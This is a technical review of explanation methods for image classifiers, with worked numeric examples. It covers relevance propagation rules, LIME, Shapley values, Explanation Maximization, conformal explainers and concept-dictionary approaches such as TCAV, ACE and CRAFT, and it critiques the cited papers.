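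The difference can be much larger. The picture (9, 7, 0, 2) had the reconstruction (8, 8, 1, 1), with an error of 3 per cent. If a classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first, the score is 2. The first atom gets 8 × (1 − 1) = 0, the second atom also gets 0, and the residual gets the whole score of 2. A user who saw these numbers would know that the dictionary can't explain this decision.

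The alpha-beta rule would hide most of the unexplained relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the classifier passes all its relevance to the first pixel, which got 8 of its 9 units of brightness from the first atom. The atom gets 1.78 units of relevance and the residual gets 0.22, so the unexplained share falls from 100 to 11 per cent. The residual's share is therefore a reliable warning only with the basic rule.

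Bach and colleagues mention that a program can redistribute a bias's relevance among the neuron's inputs, which can also hide the bias's share. In the three-pixel example, spreading the bias's relevance equally would give the atoms 3.5 and 1.5, and nothing would appear unexplained. The first atom would also get credit for a pixel it doesn't cover.

The Naples papers show the atoms with the highest relevance but don't report the residual's share, although the calculation provides it with almost no extra computation. Positive and negative amounts can still cancel in a total, so it is better to keep the residual's relevance separate for each pixel. This gives a heat map of what the atoms missed. If a classifier had learned to rely on a small white mark that the dictionary left out, the mark should stand out on this map.

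### Working down a hierarchy

With a hierarchy of regions, a program can find the most relevant large region and then the most relevant part inside it. Apicella and colleagues (2022) did this with three levels of regions, and in some of their figures they follow the two most relevant large regions down to the finest level. Under the basic rule, a region's score equals the sum of its parts' scores, so a user can see how a total of 0.30 for a bird's head divides between the beak and the plumage.

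However, working downwards can miss the most relevant part. Suppose the four pixels have relevances (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2). The two large regions score 0.1 and 0.3, so the program chooses the second region and then the fourth pixel, which has relevance 0.2. It never searches the first region, which contains the pixel with relevance 0.5. Searching the finest level directly would avoid this, but the user would have to look through many more regions.

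The group also used this procedure on images the network misclassified. For the dog labelled "poodle", it picked out the wig. In another photograph, which the network labelled "bow tie", a cat's head is near the neck of a shirt and the rest of its body is hidden. The paper suggests that the shape and position of the head may have misled the network.

The head's position is a plausible explanation for the "bow tie" mistake, but region scores can only show that the head was relevant. An experimenter could test the explanation by moving the head to another part of the picture. If the "bow tie" score stayed high, the position wouldn't explain the mistake.

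The relevance scores also explain only why "bow tie" scored high, not why it scored higher than "cat". LRP can explain this by starting from the difference between the two class scores. Each region's relevance is then its relevance for "bow tie" minus its relevance for "cat".

### Are latent variables parts?

The third decoder in the 2022 paper comes from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder describes a picture with a few numbers, called latent variables, and gives a range of values for each. The decoder rebuilds the picture from values picked at random within those ranges. Training aims to make the rebuilt picture match the original and to keep the values close to a bell curve centred on 0. The group used a version called β-VAE, which gives the second aim more weight and tends to make different latent variables control different properties.

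For its face photographs, the group used ten latent variables and adapted VGG16 to label the faces "male" or "female". LRP then gave each latent variable a relevance. A latent variable has no fixed appearance to display, so the group changed the two most relevant variables, kept the other eight fixed, and decoded the results to infer properties such as hair length.

These latent variables are properties of the image rather than parts of it, because they have no location. They still count as mid-level features if people can recognise what they control, but the method doesn't ensure this. The user has to look at a series of altered faces and work out what they have in common, which is some of the interpreting that mid-level explanations were supposed to remove. If a variable changes hair length, face shape and lighting together, its relevance score covers all three, and the explanation can't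 show which of them affected the classifier.

Relevance also means something different here. With regions, a 0 in the code means that a part is missing, but for a latent variable, 0 is usually close to the average. Suppose one variable ran from −2 for short hair to 2 for long hair, and the "female" score rose by 1 for each unit. Under the basic rule, long hair would get a relevance of 2 and short hair −2. Hair of average length would get 0, even if the classifier used only hair length. These numbers explain how a face's score differs from an average face's, which may be useful, but a user could easily read the 0 as "hair didn't matter".

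Some of the relevance also goes to the decoder's biases. When all ten latent variables are 0, the biases alone produce roughly an average face, so the part of the score that depends on features common to most faces goes to the biases and not to the latent variables. Another part of the relevance goes to the residual, because ten numbers can't record every detail of a face. A ranking of latent variables leaves out both parts.

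### When the explanation barely depends on the class

The quality of these scores also depends on how relevance is calculated inside the classifier. Sixt and colleagues found a serious flaw in several popular rules, including the alpha-beta rule. When they applied this rule to VGG16 with α = 1 and β = 0, the heat maps explaining the same picture as "Persian cat" and as "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

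The cause is that this rule only ever passes on positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each one passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other. If the relevance for one class starts entirely at the first neuron and the relevance for another class starts at the second, it develops as follows:

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
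| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After one layer | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| After two layers | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| After three layers | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After relevance passes back through enough layers, its starting point hardly affects the heat map, which mostly reflects the early layers. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly general conditions and measured it on 200 ImageNet pictures with VGG16 and the deeper ResNet-50. The effect still occurred with α = 2 and β = 1, although negative shares slow it down. Large enough values of α and β avoided it but made the heat maps noisy.

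This matters for the 2022 Naples paper, which used the alpha-beta rule on VGG16, because the regions it highlighted for "bow tie" might have been nearly the same for "cat". The paper reports that replacing the most relevant regions with noise lowered the class score, but that doesn't show the regions are specific to the class, because covering an animal lowers the score of almost any label that depends on the animal. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how such heat maps can look sensible and agree with tests that cover parts of the picture, even though randomizing the network's weights hardly changes them. A simple check is to score the regions for an unrelated class too, since a ranking that stays the same doesn't explain the label.

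The basic rule doesn't have this flaw, since it amounts to the gradient times the input, but its heat maps are noisy. Noise should matter less for regions than for single pixels, because summing over many pixels cancels some of it. Mid-level explanations may therefore need the alpha-beta rule less than heat maps do.

Researchers haven't settled on one rule for passing relevance back. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticizes the need to adjust the settings, or mix several rules, for each dataset. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) still compared four rules by experiment, including epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta, on a network that takes graphs as input.

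### Transformers

The Naples group tested its method on VGG16 and on a small network of its own. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. Their attention layers combine each patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the other patches' numbers, using weights that the network calculates from the picture. The basic rule divides relevance among inputs with fixed weights, so it has no obvious way to handle an attention weight multiplied by a patch's number, because both depend on the picture.

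*XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributed unreliable explanations of transformers mainly to the attention layers and to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each list of numbers. For attention, it proposed the method now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed, so they get no relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the layers between the attention layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed AttnLRP, which instead splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. They tested it on language models and vision transformers and reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives.

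*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when relevance is split equally between the factors of a product, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, a network can calculate 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4. The 4 then receives a relevance of 12, and the product in brackets receives the other 12, which splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the network calculates 2 × (3 × 4) instead, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each. Yet setting any of the three numbers to 0 would lower the result by 24, which suggests that they matter equally.

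You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing one input changes the output. In a purely linear network, these scores equal those from LRP. In tests of the language model BERT on two film-review datasets, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, especially in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did better in tests that add or remove many inputs in order of relevance. The best method therefore depends on the test, and results for text may not carry over to images.

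LRP is practical to run on transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models in one backward pass by changing how gradients are calculated at a few types of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations, so a new type of layer doesn't need its own rule.

To use the Naples method with a transformer, a researcher would keep the decoder and change only the rules inside the classifier. However, a transformer also adds numbers to each patch to encode its position, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP neglected the relevance of position. Relevance assigned to these numbers never reaches a pixel, so it can't reach a region or an atom either. The features would then account for less than the full score even if the residual were zero.

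## Scoring features by querying the classifier

Relevance propagation needs a rule for every type of layer in the network, and researchers still disagree about the rules for transformers. A program can avoid these rules by altering the picture, sending the altered copies to the classifier and comparing the scores. This works with any classifier that returns scores, even one on someone else's server. However, it takes many runs of the classifier, and each run shows how the classifier treats an altered picture rather than the original.

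Suppose a segmentation algorithm divides a photograph into two regions, a fox's head and its tail. A program can keep or remove each region, which gives four copies. Their scores for "fox", made up for this example, are:

| Head | Tail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.90 |
| kept | removed | 0.50 |
| removed | kept | 0.30 |
| removed | removed | 0.10 |

The tail adds 0.40 to the score when the head is present and 0.20 when it isn't. Any method that gives the tail a single relevance value has to combine these two numbers.

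### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), combines them by fitting a simple model to the scores. It works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions and describe each altered copy by a list **z**, with a 1 for every region kept and a 0 for every region removed.
2. Make many copies with random regions removed, fill the gaps with a plain colour, and record the classifier's score f(**z**) for each.
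3. Give each copy a weight π(**z**), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model, g(**z**) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, to the scores.
5. Use the coefficient wᵢ as the relevance of region i.

The fitting step minimises

Σ π(**z**) (f(**z**) − g(**z**))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated surrogates, for example ones that use too many regions.

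For the fox, let the original have a weight of 1, the two copies with one region missing 0.5 each, and the copy with both missing 0.2. Without a penalty, the best surrogate is

g = 0 + 0.54 × head + 0.34 × tail.

The surrogate predicts 0.88, 0.54, 0.34 and 0 for the four copies. Its largest error, 0.10, is on the copy with the smallest weight. It accounts for 98 per cent of the weighted variation in the scores, so it fits well.

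The coefficients depend on the weights. With equal weights for all four copies, they would be 0.50 for the head and 0.30 for the tail. If the weight of the empty copy shrank towards 0, they would approach 0.60 and 0.40, the drops in score from removing only the head or only the tail. The head ranks first in each case, but anyone comparing coefficients from two LIME programs should check that both use the same weights.

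### Unstable rankings and poor fits

Two LIME runs on the same picture can disagree because each draws its own random copies. In the example, suppose a run happens to miss one of the four copies. The surrogate then fits the other three exactly, and the result depends on which one is missing:

| Copy missed | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| both kept | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| only the head kept | 0.60 | 0.20 |
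| only the tail kept | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| both removed | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In one case, the head and the tail get equal scores. If the tail had added the same amount with and without the head, all four fits would have agreed. Random copies therefore cause disagreement only because the classifier isn't additive, which also makes a linear surrogate fit badly.

The usual way to reduce instability is to use more copies or fewer regions. With ten regions there are only 1,024 possible copies, so a program can try them all and get the same answer every time. But the surrogate can still fit the classifier badly even when the answer is stable.

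Suppose the two regions are a fox's ears, and either ear is enough for the classifier. The score is 0.90 if at least one ear is present and 0.10 if both are missing. With the same weights as before, LIME gives each ear a coefficient of 0.24, and the surrogate accounts for only 45 per cent of the weighted variation because no linear model can represent the rule that either ear is enough. A user who saw only the coefficients would conclude that each ear had a modest effect, when removing one ear leaves the score unchanged and removing both lowers it to 0.10.

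Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME's surrogate as a model learned locally, around the prediction it explains, so it doesn't need to imitate the classifier everywhere. But learning locally requires copies that are close to the original, and often they aren't. If a program decides by coin toss whether to keep each of 21 regions, fewer than one copy in a thousand has three regions or fewer missing. A run with 256 copies will probably contain none, leaving the weights no nearby copies to emphasise. Removing only a few regions at a time would produce nearby copies, but then the program might never remove both ears together.

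In their 2020 paper on computing relevance, Apicella and colleagues blame the surrogate for cases where LIME highlighted different regions from their own method. They suggest that LIME may have trained it badly or that a linear model may be too simple. Apart from a test that altered regions in order of relevance, their evidence is that their own explanations were closer to what a person would expect, such as a bird's body rather than the twigs behind it. A classifier may well rely on twigs, so matching expectations doesn't show that LIME was wrong. The surrogate's fit is more informative, and LIME users should check it before looking at the coefficients.

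### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the regions and the winnings are the class score. To calculate them, imagine adding the regions to an empty picture one at a time, and credit each region with the change in the score when it arrives. The order makes a difference:

- If the head comes first, it adds 0.40 and the tail then adds 0.40.
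- If the tail comes first, it adds 0.20 and the head then adds 0.60.

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 0.50 for the head and 0.30 for the tail. For n regions, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S) − v(S without i)] / C(n − 1, |S| − 1).

The sum runs over every set S of regions that contains region i. Here v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are present, |S| is the number of regions in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

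As Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) set out in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, this is the only way of sharing out the score that has certain properties. They include the following:

- The values add up to the difference between the scores of the whole picture and the empty one. For the fox, 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.90 − 0.10.
- Two regions that always make the same difference get the same value.
- A region that never makes a difference gets 0.
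- If a program adds two scores together, each region's values for the two also add up.

Because of the last property, a region's Shapley value for "fox rather than dog" is its value for "fox" minus its value for "dog".

These properties guarantee a fair division, but not a good description of the classifier. The two interchangeable ears get 0.40 each, and so do two ears that each add 0.40 independently of the other. These classifiers behave very differently, but a user can't distinguish them by the values.

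LIME and Shapley values are closely related, because KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with special weights. In the fox example, the surrogate must match the scores of the whole and empty pictures exactly, and the other two copies get equal weight. Its coefficients are then the Shapley values, 0.50 and 0.30.

### The cost of trying every combination

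An exact calculation for n regions needs the scores of all 2ⁿ copies, which is 32,768 copies for 15 regions and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 50. At 1,000 pictures a second, a classifier would need more than 35,000 years to score the copies for 50 regions.

Trying a random selection of orders can reduce the computation. Li and colleagues instead assume that a region interacts mainly with its neighbours. They use SLIC to divide each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A segment's neighbours are those that touch or resemble it. For each segment, the program picks five neighbours at random and calculates a Shapley value within that group, leaving the rest of the picture in place. This takes about 2⁵ = 32 combinations per segment, or roughly 4,600 for all 145.

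Including similar segments matters in cases like the fox's ears, which don't touch. If the group around one ear doesn't include the other, the other ear is always in the picture, so the first ear gets a value of 0. However, the program needs access to the network's activations to find similar segments, though not to find touching ones.

To test the method, Li and colleagues averaged the values over many pictures to find the most important concepts for each of 20 ImageNet classes. They then removed these concepts and measured the classifier's accuracy. They compared the method with others, including occlusion, which removes one segment at a time and records the drop in the score, and Shapley values estimated by random sampling.

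| Method | Accuracy after removing the top concept (%) | Accuracy after removing the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 34.5 | 5.9 |
| Neighbour method | 34.2 | 4.7 |

Occlusion needs only one query per segment and was almost as good at finding the top concept, so the extra queries mainly improved the ranking of the concepts below it. Li and colleagues concluded that five neighbours were enough, but their results were still improving at that point. In a test on five classes, accuracy after removal (lower is better) fell from 36.4 to 32.4 per cent when they went from four neighbours to five.

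### Explain Any Concept

Another way to save queries is to have fewer regions and to replace the classifier with a cheap imitation. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, do both. Their method has three phases:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines the objects and parts in the picture, and each outline becomes a concept.
2. The program builds a surrogate that imitates the classifier on this one picture. Sun and colleagues call this a "per-input equivalent".
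3. The program uses the surrogate to work out how much each concept contributed.

The last phase saves computation. If SAM finds 12 concepts, there are 4,096 combinations of them. A program might query the real classifier on a few hundred of these, fit the surrogate to the outputs, and then run the surrogate on all 4,096, which takes almost no computation.

This is worthwhile only if the surrogate can represent interactions. The Shapley values of a plain weighted sum, like LIME's, are just its coefficients, so the last phase would add nothing. A surrogate that can represent interactions needs enough real queries to learn them. If no query removes both of the fox's ears, the surrogate has no data on that case, and any mistake it makes there will carry over into the Shapley values, even if they are calculated exactly.

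Sun and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and described its performance against common explanation methods as "highly encouraging". The results depend on SAM finding suitable parts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) mentions the risk of misapplying the method to medical images and explaining a prediction with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

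Newer segmentation models could also name the regions. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, presents a model that finds everything in a picture matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". A user could ask for "tail" and "ear" and get a labelled score for each, but would get no score for anything they didn't ask for.

### Explanation Maximization

LIME and Shapley values work by taking parts away. Explanation Maximization, the procedure in the Naples group's dictionary paper of 2020, puts a picture together from dictionary atoms. It looks for a code **h** whose reconstruction V**h** gets a high probability for the class, resembles the original picture **x** and uses few atoms. The search should maximise

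log Pr(c | V**h**) − λ₁‖V**h** − **x**‖² + λ₂S(**h**), with no negative entries in **h**.

Pr(c | V**h**) is the probability that the classifier gives class c for the reconstruction, and S measures how sparse the code is. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on resemblance and sparsity.

The printed paper has a plus sign before the distance term, both in the formula and in the listed procedure. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes the term as a way to keep the reconstruction close to the picture, and a plus sign would raise the score as the distance grows. Suppose one code gives a probability of 0.90 at a squared distance of 1, and another gives 0.95 at a squared distance of 10. With λ₁ = 0.1 and equal sparsity, the second code scores higher under the printed formula (0.95 against −0.01), while the first scores higher with a minus sign (−0.21 against −1.05).

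The search goes as follows:

1. Start from a code of random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Build the reconstruction and get the classifier's probability for the class.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that increases the objective.
4. Apply Hoyer's projection, which makes the code sparse and removes negative weights.
5. Adjust λ₁ by 1 per cent, down if the objective has almost stopped changing and up if it hasn't, and set λ₂ to 1 − λ₁.
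6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the code settles, then show the atoms with the largest weights.

The group describes the procedure as model-agnostic, but step 3 needs the gradient of the classifier's output. A program with access only to outputs has to estimate the gradient by changing one weight at a time. With 25 atoms, this takes about 26 queries per step, or 13,000 for a 500-step search.

If λ₁ starts at 0.5 and rises 70 times in a row, it exceeds 1, so λ₂ becomes negative and the objective penalises sparse codes. The paper gives no limit that would prevent this.

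### What the weights measure

Apicella and colleagues interpret an atom's weight as its importance for the classifier's answer. But an atom can get a large weight just because it is bright in the picture.

Take a T-shirt whose ordinary code has a weight of 1.0 for the body and 0.2 for a sleeve. Suppose that the classifier ignores the body, and that the log probability of "T-shirt" rises by 0.6 for each unit of sleeve. The sleeve atom covers two pixels and doesn't overlap with the body. Leaving sparsity aside, the search increases the sleeve's weight u until the gain in log probability equals the cost in distance:

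0.6 = 2 × λ₁ × 2 × (u − 0.2).

With λ₁ = 0.5, the sleeve's weight is 0.5. The body stays at 1.0 and ranks first, although the classifier doesn't use it. With λ₁ = 0.1, the sleeve ranks first with a weight of 1.7. The ranking therefore depends on λ₁, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

A simple improvement would be to subtract the ordinary code from the one the search returns. In this example the body would get 0 and the sleeve 0.3 or 1.5, so the sleeve would rank first with either setting.

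The search can also end in different places depending on where it starts, because the classifier's probability can have many local peaks. Running it from several starting points would show whether this affects a particular picture. In their later paper, Apicella and colleagues themselves list the number of settings as a reason to doubt the results. On photographs of facial expressions, they found the atoms from Explanation Maximization more muddled than those from relevance propagation.

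### Why a T-shirt and not a jumper?

To answer a contrastive question, the program runs the search twice on the same picture. For a picture labelled "T-shirt", one search maximises the probability of "T-shirt" and the other the probability of "jumper". The user sees the top five atoms from each search. In the group's example, the "T-shirt" atoms include a pair of short sleeves and the "jumper" atoms include long ones.

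(The printed formula for "jumper" contains another misprint, which adds the picture to the reconstruction instead of subtracting it.)

The method works best when the two classes are similar. For a handwritten 4 that the user might have expected to be a 9, it showed an extra stroke that would close the loop at the top. For a boot and a jumper, the two sets of atoms had nothing in common, so the user learns only that boots and jumpers look different. For a sneaker and a sandal, the two sets began with the same atoms in a different order, and the user has to interpret that difference.

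The search for "jumper" finds what would make the classifier output "jumper". That is a reasonable answer for a user who asks what would have had to be different, but it doesn't prove that the missing sleeves were the reason. The reconstruction differs from the photograph in other ways too, such as a missing logo, and one of those differences may have changed the label. An experimenter can check by adding only the long sleeves to the original picture. If the label changes to "jumper", the lack of long sleeves was at least enough to prevent that label.

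For the class the classifier actually chose, finding atoms that get a high probability is weaker evidence. If the real reason for the label was a printed logo that no atom can reproduce, the search may still find that a body and two short sleeves get a high probability for "T-shirt". The dictionary does at least rule out most of the noise-like patterns that searches often produce when they can change every pixel freely, because a sum of a few positive atoms can't imitate them.

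### How many features to show

All these procedures score every feature, so someone has to decide how many to display. Showing the top three or five is simple, but one label may take more regions to explain than another.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use a test to choose how many regions to display. The displayed regions should be sufficient, meaning that the classifier gives the same label when it is given only those regions. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. It starts from pixel scores, which any method can produce, and has two stages.

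In the calibration stage, the program takes a collection of pictures and their scores. For each picture i, it finds the highest threshold σᵢ at which the label survives if it keeps only the regions with enough pixels scoring at least σᵢ. It then chooses one threshold σ for all future pictures. With k calibration pictures and an accepted error rate ε, σ is the highest of the thresholds for which

(number of pictures with σᵢ ≥ σ, plus 1) / (k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

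With 999 pictures and a 5 per cent error rate, at least 949 pictures must have a threshold of σ or higher. In the second stage, the program explains a new picture by showing every region with enough pixels above σ.

Alkhatib and Lowry tried this on six collections of pictures with SLIC regions and several scoring methods. The most compact explanations usually came from FastSHAP, a network trained in advance to estimate Shapley values in one pass. For a collection of ten kinds of animal, the results were:

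| Confidence level (1 − ε) | Share of the picture shown | Share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 24% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 18% | 88.2% |
| 85% | 14% | 84.4% |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent doubles the size of the explanation. Regions also worked much better than single pixels. For pictures of dogs and cats scored with GradientSHAP, regions covering 49 per cent of the picture kept 95 per cent of the labels, while single pixels covering 88 per cent kept only 79 per cent.

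The share of labels kept was often below the confidence level. With FastSHAP on a collection of pet photographs, it was 90.5 per cent at a confidence level of 95 per cent. With 2,733 test pictures, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The guarantee assumes that the calibration pictures and the new ones come independently from the same source. It also seems to assume that a label kept at one threshold is kept at every lower one. But a lower threshold adds regions, which can change the label. For example, the classifier might label a fox's face alone "fox" but label the face with a collar "dog".

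A method can also keep a high share of labels without giving useful explanations. KernelSHAP kept 95.7 per cent of the labels on the animal pictures, but mostly by showing the user the entire picture. Its explanations covered 94.5 per cent of the picture on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. That is the largest deviation possible for this average, and it occurs only if every explanation covers either the whole picture or none of it.

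A more direct method for a single picture is to add regions in order of relevance until the classifier returns the original label. With 50 regions, this takes at most 50 queries, needs no calibration pictures and checks the picture the user asked about. The conformal method is more useful for explaining many pictures quickly, because after calibration it chooses regions without further queries. With both methods, whether the regions are "sufficient" depends on what fills the rest of the picture. Alkhatib and Lowry fill it with a single fixed value.

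### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Queries for one picture | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Hundreds to thousands | Regions contribute separately | Poor fit when regions interact, and rankings that change between runs |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ for n regions, fewer with approximations | An average over all combinations describes the region's role | High cost, and the same values for classifiers that behave differently |
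| Explanation Maximization | About one per atom at each step, without gradients | The dictionary contains what the classifier responds to | Large weights for bright atoms that the classifier ignores |

With about ten regions, there is little reason to choose between LIME and Shapley values, because the same 1,024 scores are enough to calculate both exactly. A user can also look up the score with both ears missing. With 50 regions, occlusion is a good first step because it needs few queries, and the program can then try combinations of the regions that seem to matter. This can miss regions that can stand in for each other, since each gets a score of 0 when it alone is hidden. Despite its problems, Explanation Maximization is useful for contrastive questions, because regions can't show a part that the picture lacks.

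## Learning the dictionary from the network's own activations

A dictionary of pixel patterns works best on small, centred pictures. Colour photographs have many pixels, and a fox's tail needs a separate atom for every place it can appear. Learning the dictionary from the activations in one of the network's inner layers, instead of from the pictures, reduces both problems.

### From pixels to activations

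Cut the classifier in two at some layer. The lower part, h, turns a picture **x** into a list of activations, **a** = h(**x**), and the upper part, g, turns that list into class scores. Recording p activations for each of n pictures gives a table A with n rows and p columns. The program then looks for two smaller tables such that

A ≈ UVᵀ.

Each column of V is an atom, now a pattern of activations, and each row of U is the code of one picture. This is the problem X ≈ VH transposed, because each picture is now a row.

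Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has two atoms, (1, 2, 0) for pointed ears and (0, 1, 1) for snow. A photograph of a fox in snow has the activations (4, 4, 2). The closest combination is

2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 5, 1),

so the code is (2, 1) and the residual is (2, −1, 1). The middle neuron takes part in both atoms. Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things in this way, which is why researchers look for patterns across neurons and don't just label each neuron.

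A dictionary learned from activations has fewer numbers to reconstruct, because the last inner layer of the network ResNet50 summarises a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in only 2,048 numbers. Tails in different positions can also produce similar activations, so one atom can cover them all. The reconstruction error is now measured on the network's activations instead of on pixels. If a classifier has learned to respond to a small white mark, the mark may change the activations a lot, so the dictionary is more likely to include it.

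The main drawback is that an atom is no longer a picture. The program has to show it indirectly, usually with the image crops in which it has the largest weight or a heat map of where it is active. The user then has to work out what the crops have in common, and may get it wrong. The Naples group's charge of circularity also applies to all the methods below.

### Concept activation vectors

In the earliest of these methods, a person chooses the concepts. Been Kim and colleagues published it in 2018 as TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". As Fel and colleagues describe it in their 2023 paper, it works as follows:

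1. A person collects pictures that show a concept, such as snow, and a set of random pictures for comparison.
2. The program records the activations of both sets at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. It takes the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. This is the concept activation vector.
5. It measures how fast a class score changes when the activations move in that direction. This rate is called a directional derivative.

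If the score for "fox" in the three-neuron example is the weighted sum with weights (1, 0.5, −1), a step along the ear atom raises it by 1 + 1 = 2, and a step along the snow atom lowers it by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Collecting the example pictures for every concept takes a lot of work.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

Ghorbani and colleagues removed the need for hand-picked examples in ACE:

1. Divide pictures of one class into regions at several scales, so that the regions might include a fox's whole head as well as one ear.
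2. Feed each region to the network and record its activations.
3. Group the activations with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept activation vector.
4. Rank the concepts with TCAV.

ACE therefore combines regions with a dictionary. Fel and colleagues warn that feeding the network cut-out segments can bias the result. A network trained on whole photographs may respond differently to an isolated ear than to an ear on a fox.

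ICE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does without segmentation. Many networks keep a grid of positions until almost the last layer, with a separate list of activations for each position, and then average over the grid. ICE works before the averaging:

1. Record the activations at every position of the grid for many pictures of one class.
2. Factorise them without negative numbers. Each position then has its own code.
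3. Show where a concept is active by turning its weights on the grid into a heat map.
4. Rank the concepts with TCAV.

Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, so the heat map can't follow the outline of a small ear.

CRAFT also uses non-negative factorisation, but it averages the activations over positions first, and it ranks concepts by Sobol indices, a statistical measure. If an ear produces an activation of 6 at one of three positions and 0 at the others, the average is 2 wherever the ear is. This is convenient for parts that move, but the code alone no longer shows where the ear was.

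Averaging may also make the atoms less well determined, because non-negative factorisation relies on zeros in the data to separate parts. A neuron's activation is often zero at a single position, but its average is zero only if the activation is zero at every position, so the data CRAFT factorises contains fewer zeros.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that these methods all minimise the same squared error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖², and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V.

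| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each code contains a single 1, and its other entries are 0 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative factorisation, NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V contain no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the codes, each with at most K non-zero entries |

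(Later papers list ICE under PCA, which researchers also proposed for finding concepts.)

The constraints explain some typical failures. K-means has to count an ear against snow as either ear or snow. PCA describes how pictures differ from their average, so it can miss something they all share. If every dog photograph contains a head but only some contain grass, PCA may find the grass and not the head. PCA can also reconstruct activations with negative values, which the network never produces because ReLU removes them.

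To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 pictures each and factorised the last inner layer of three networks. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative error | Sparsity | Stability | FID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

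Lower is better in every column except sparsity.

- **Relative error** compares the size of the residual with the size of the activations.
- **Sparsity** is the share of zeros in the codes. (The paper's text defines it as the share of non-zero entries, but its figures only make sense the other way round.)
- **Stability** measures how much the atoms change when the program learns them from different subsets of the pictures. The program pairs up the atoms from two subsets as well as it can and compares their directions. The paper describes the result as a similarity but marks low values as good, so the numbers are probably distances.
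- **FID** measures how far the reconstructed activations, as a collection, are from the real ones.
- **OOD**, short for "out of distribution", measures how far a single reconstruction is from the nearest real activations.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best compromise. It rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA, and its atoms change much less. But none of the methods comes close to fully reconstructing this layer's activations. If the relative error is a ratio of lengths, as its name suggests, NMF leaves 0.57², or about 32 per cent, of the squared length in the residual.

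NMF's codes also use more concepts than they appear to. A k-means code has one non-zero entry, so a sparsity of 0.95 means it has about 20 entries in total. If NMF had the same number of concepts, a picture would use about 11 of them on average, which is too many for a short explanation unless the program shows only the most important.

The researchers also repeated the comparison at four depths of ResNet50. The last layer generally scored best, which supports the usual practice of using a deep layer, but only for networks of this kind.

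### How much a concept contributes

A concept can be common in images of a class without affecting the class score. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, which may help to reconstruct the activations even if the network recognises the dog without it. The importance of each concept is therefore measured separately, after the dictionary has been learned. The program passes the reconstruction **u**Vᵀ through the upper part of the network, g, and measures how the class score depends on the entries of the code **u**. Any method that scores pixels or regions can score concepts in this way.

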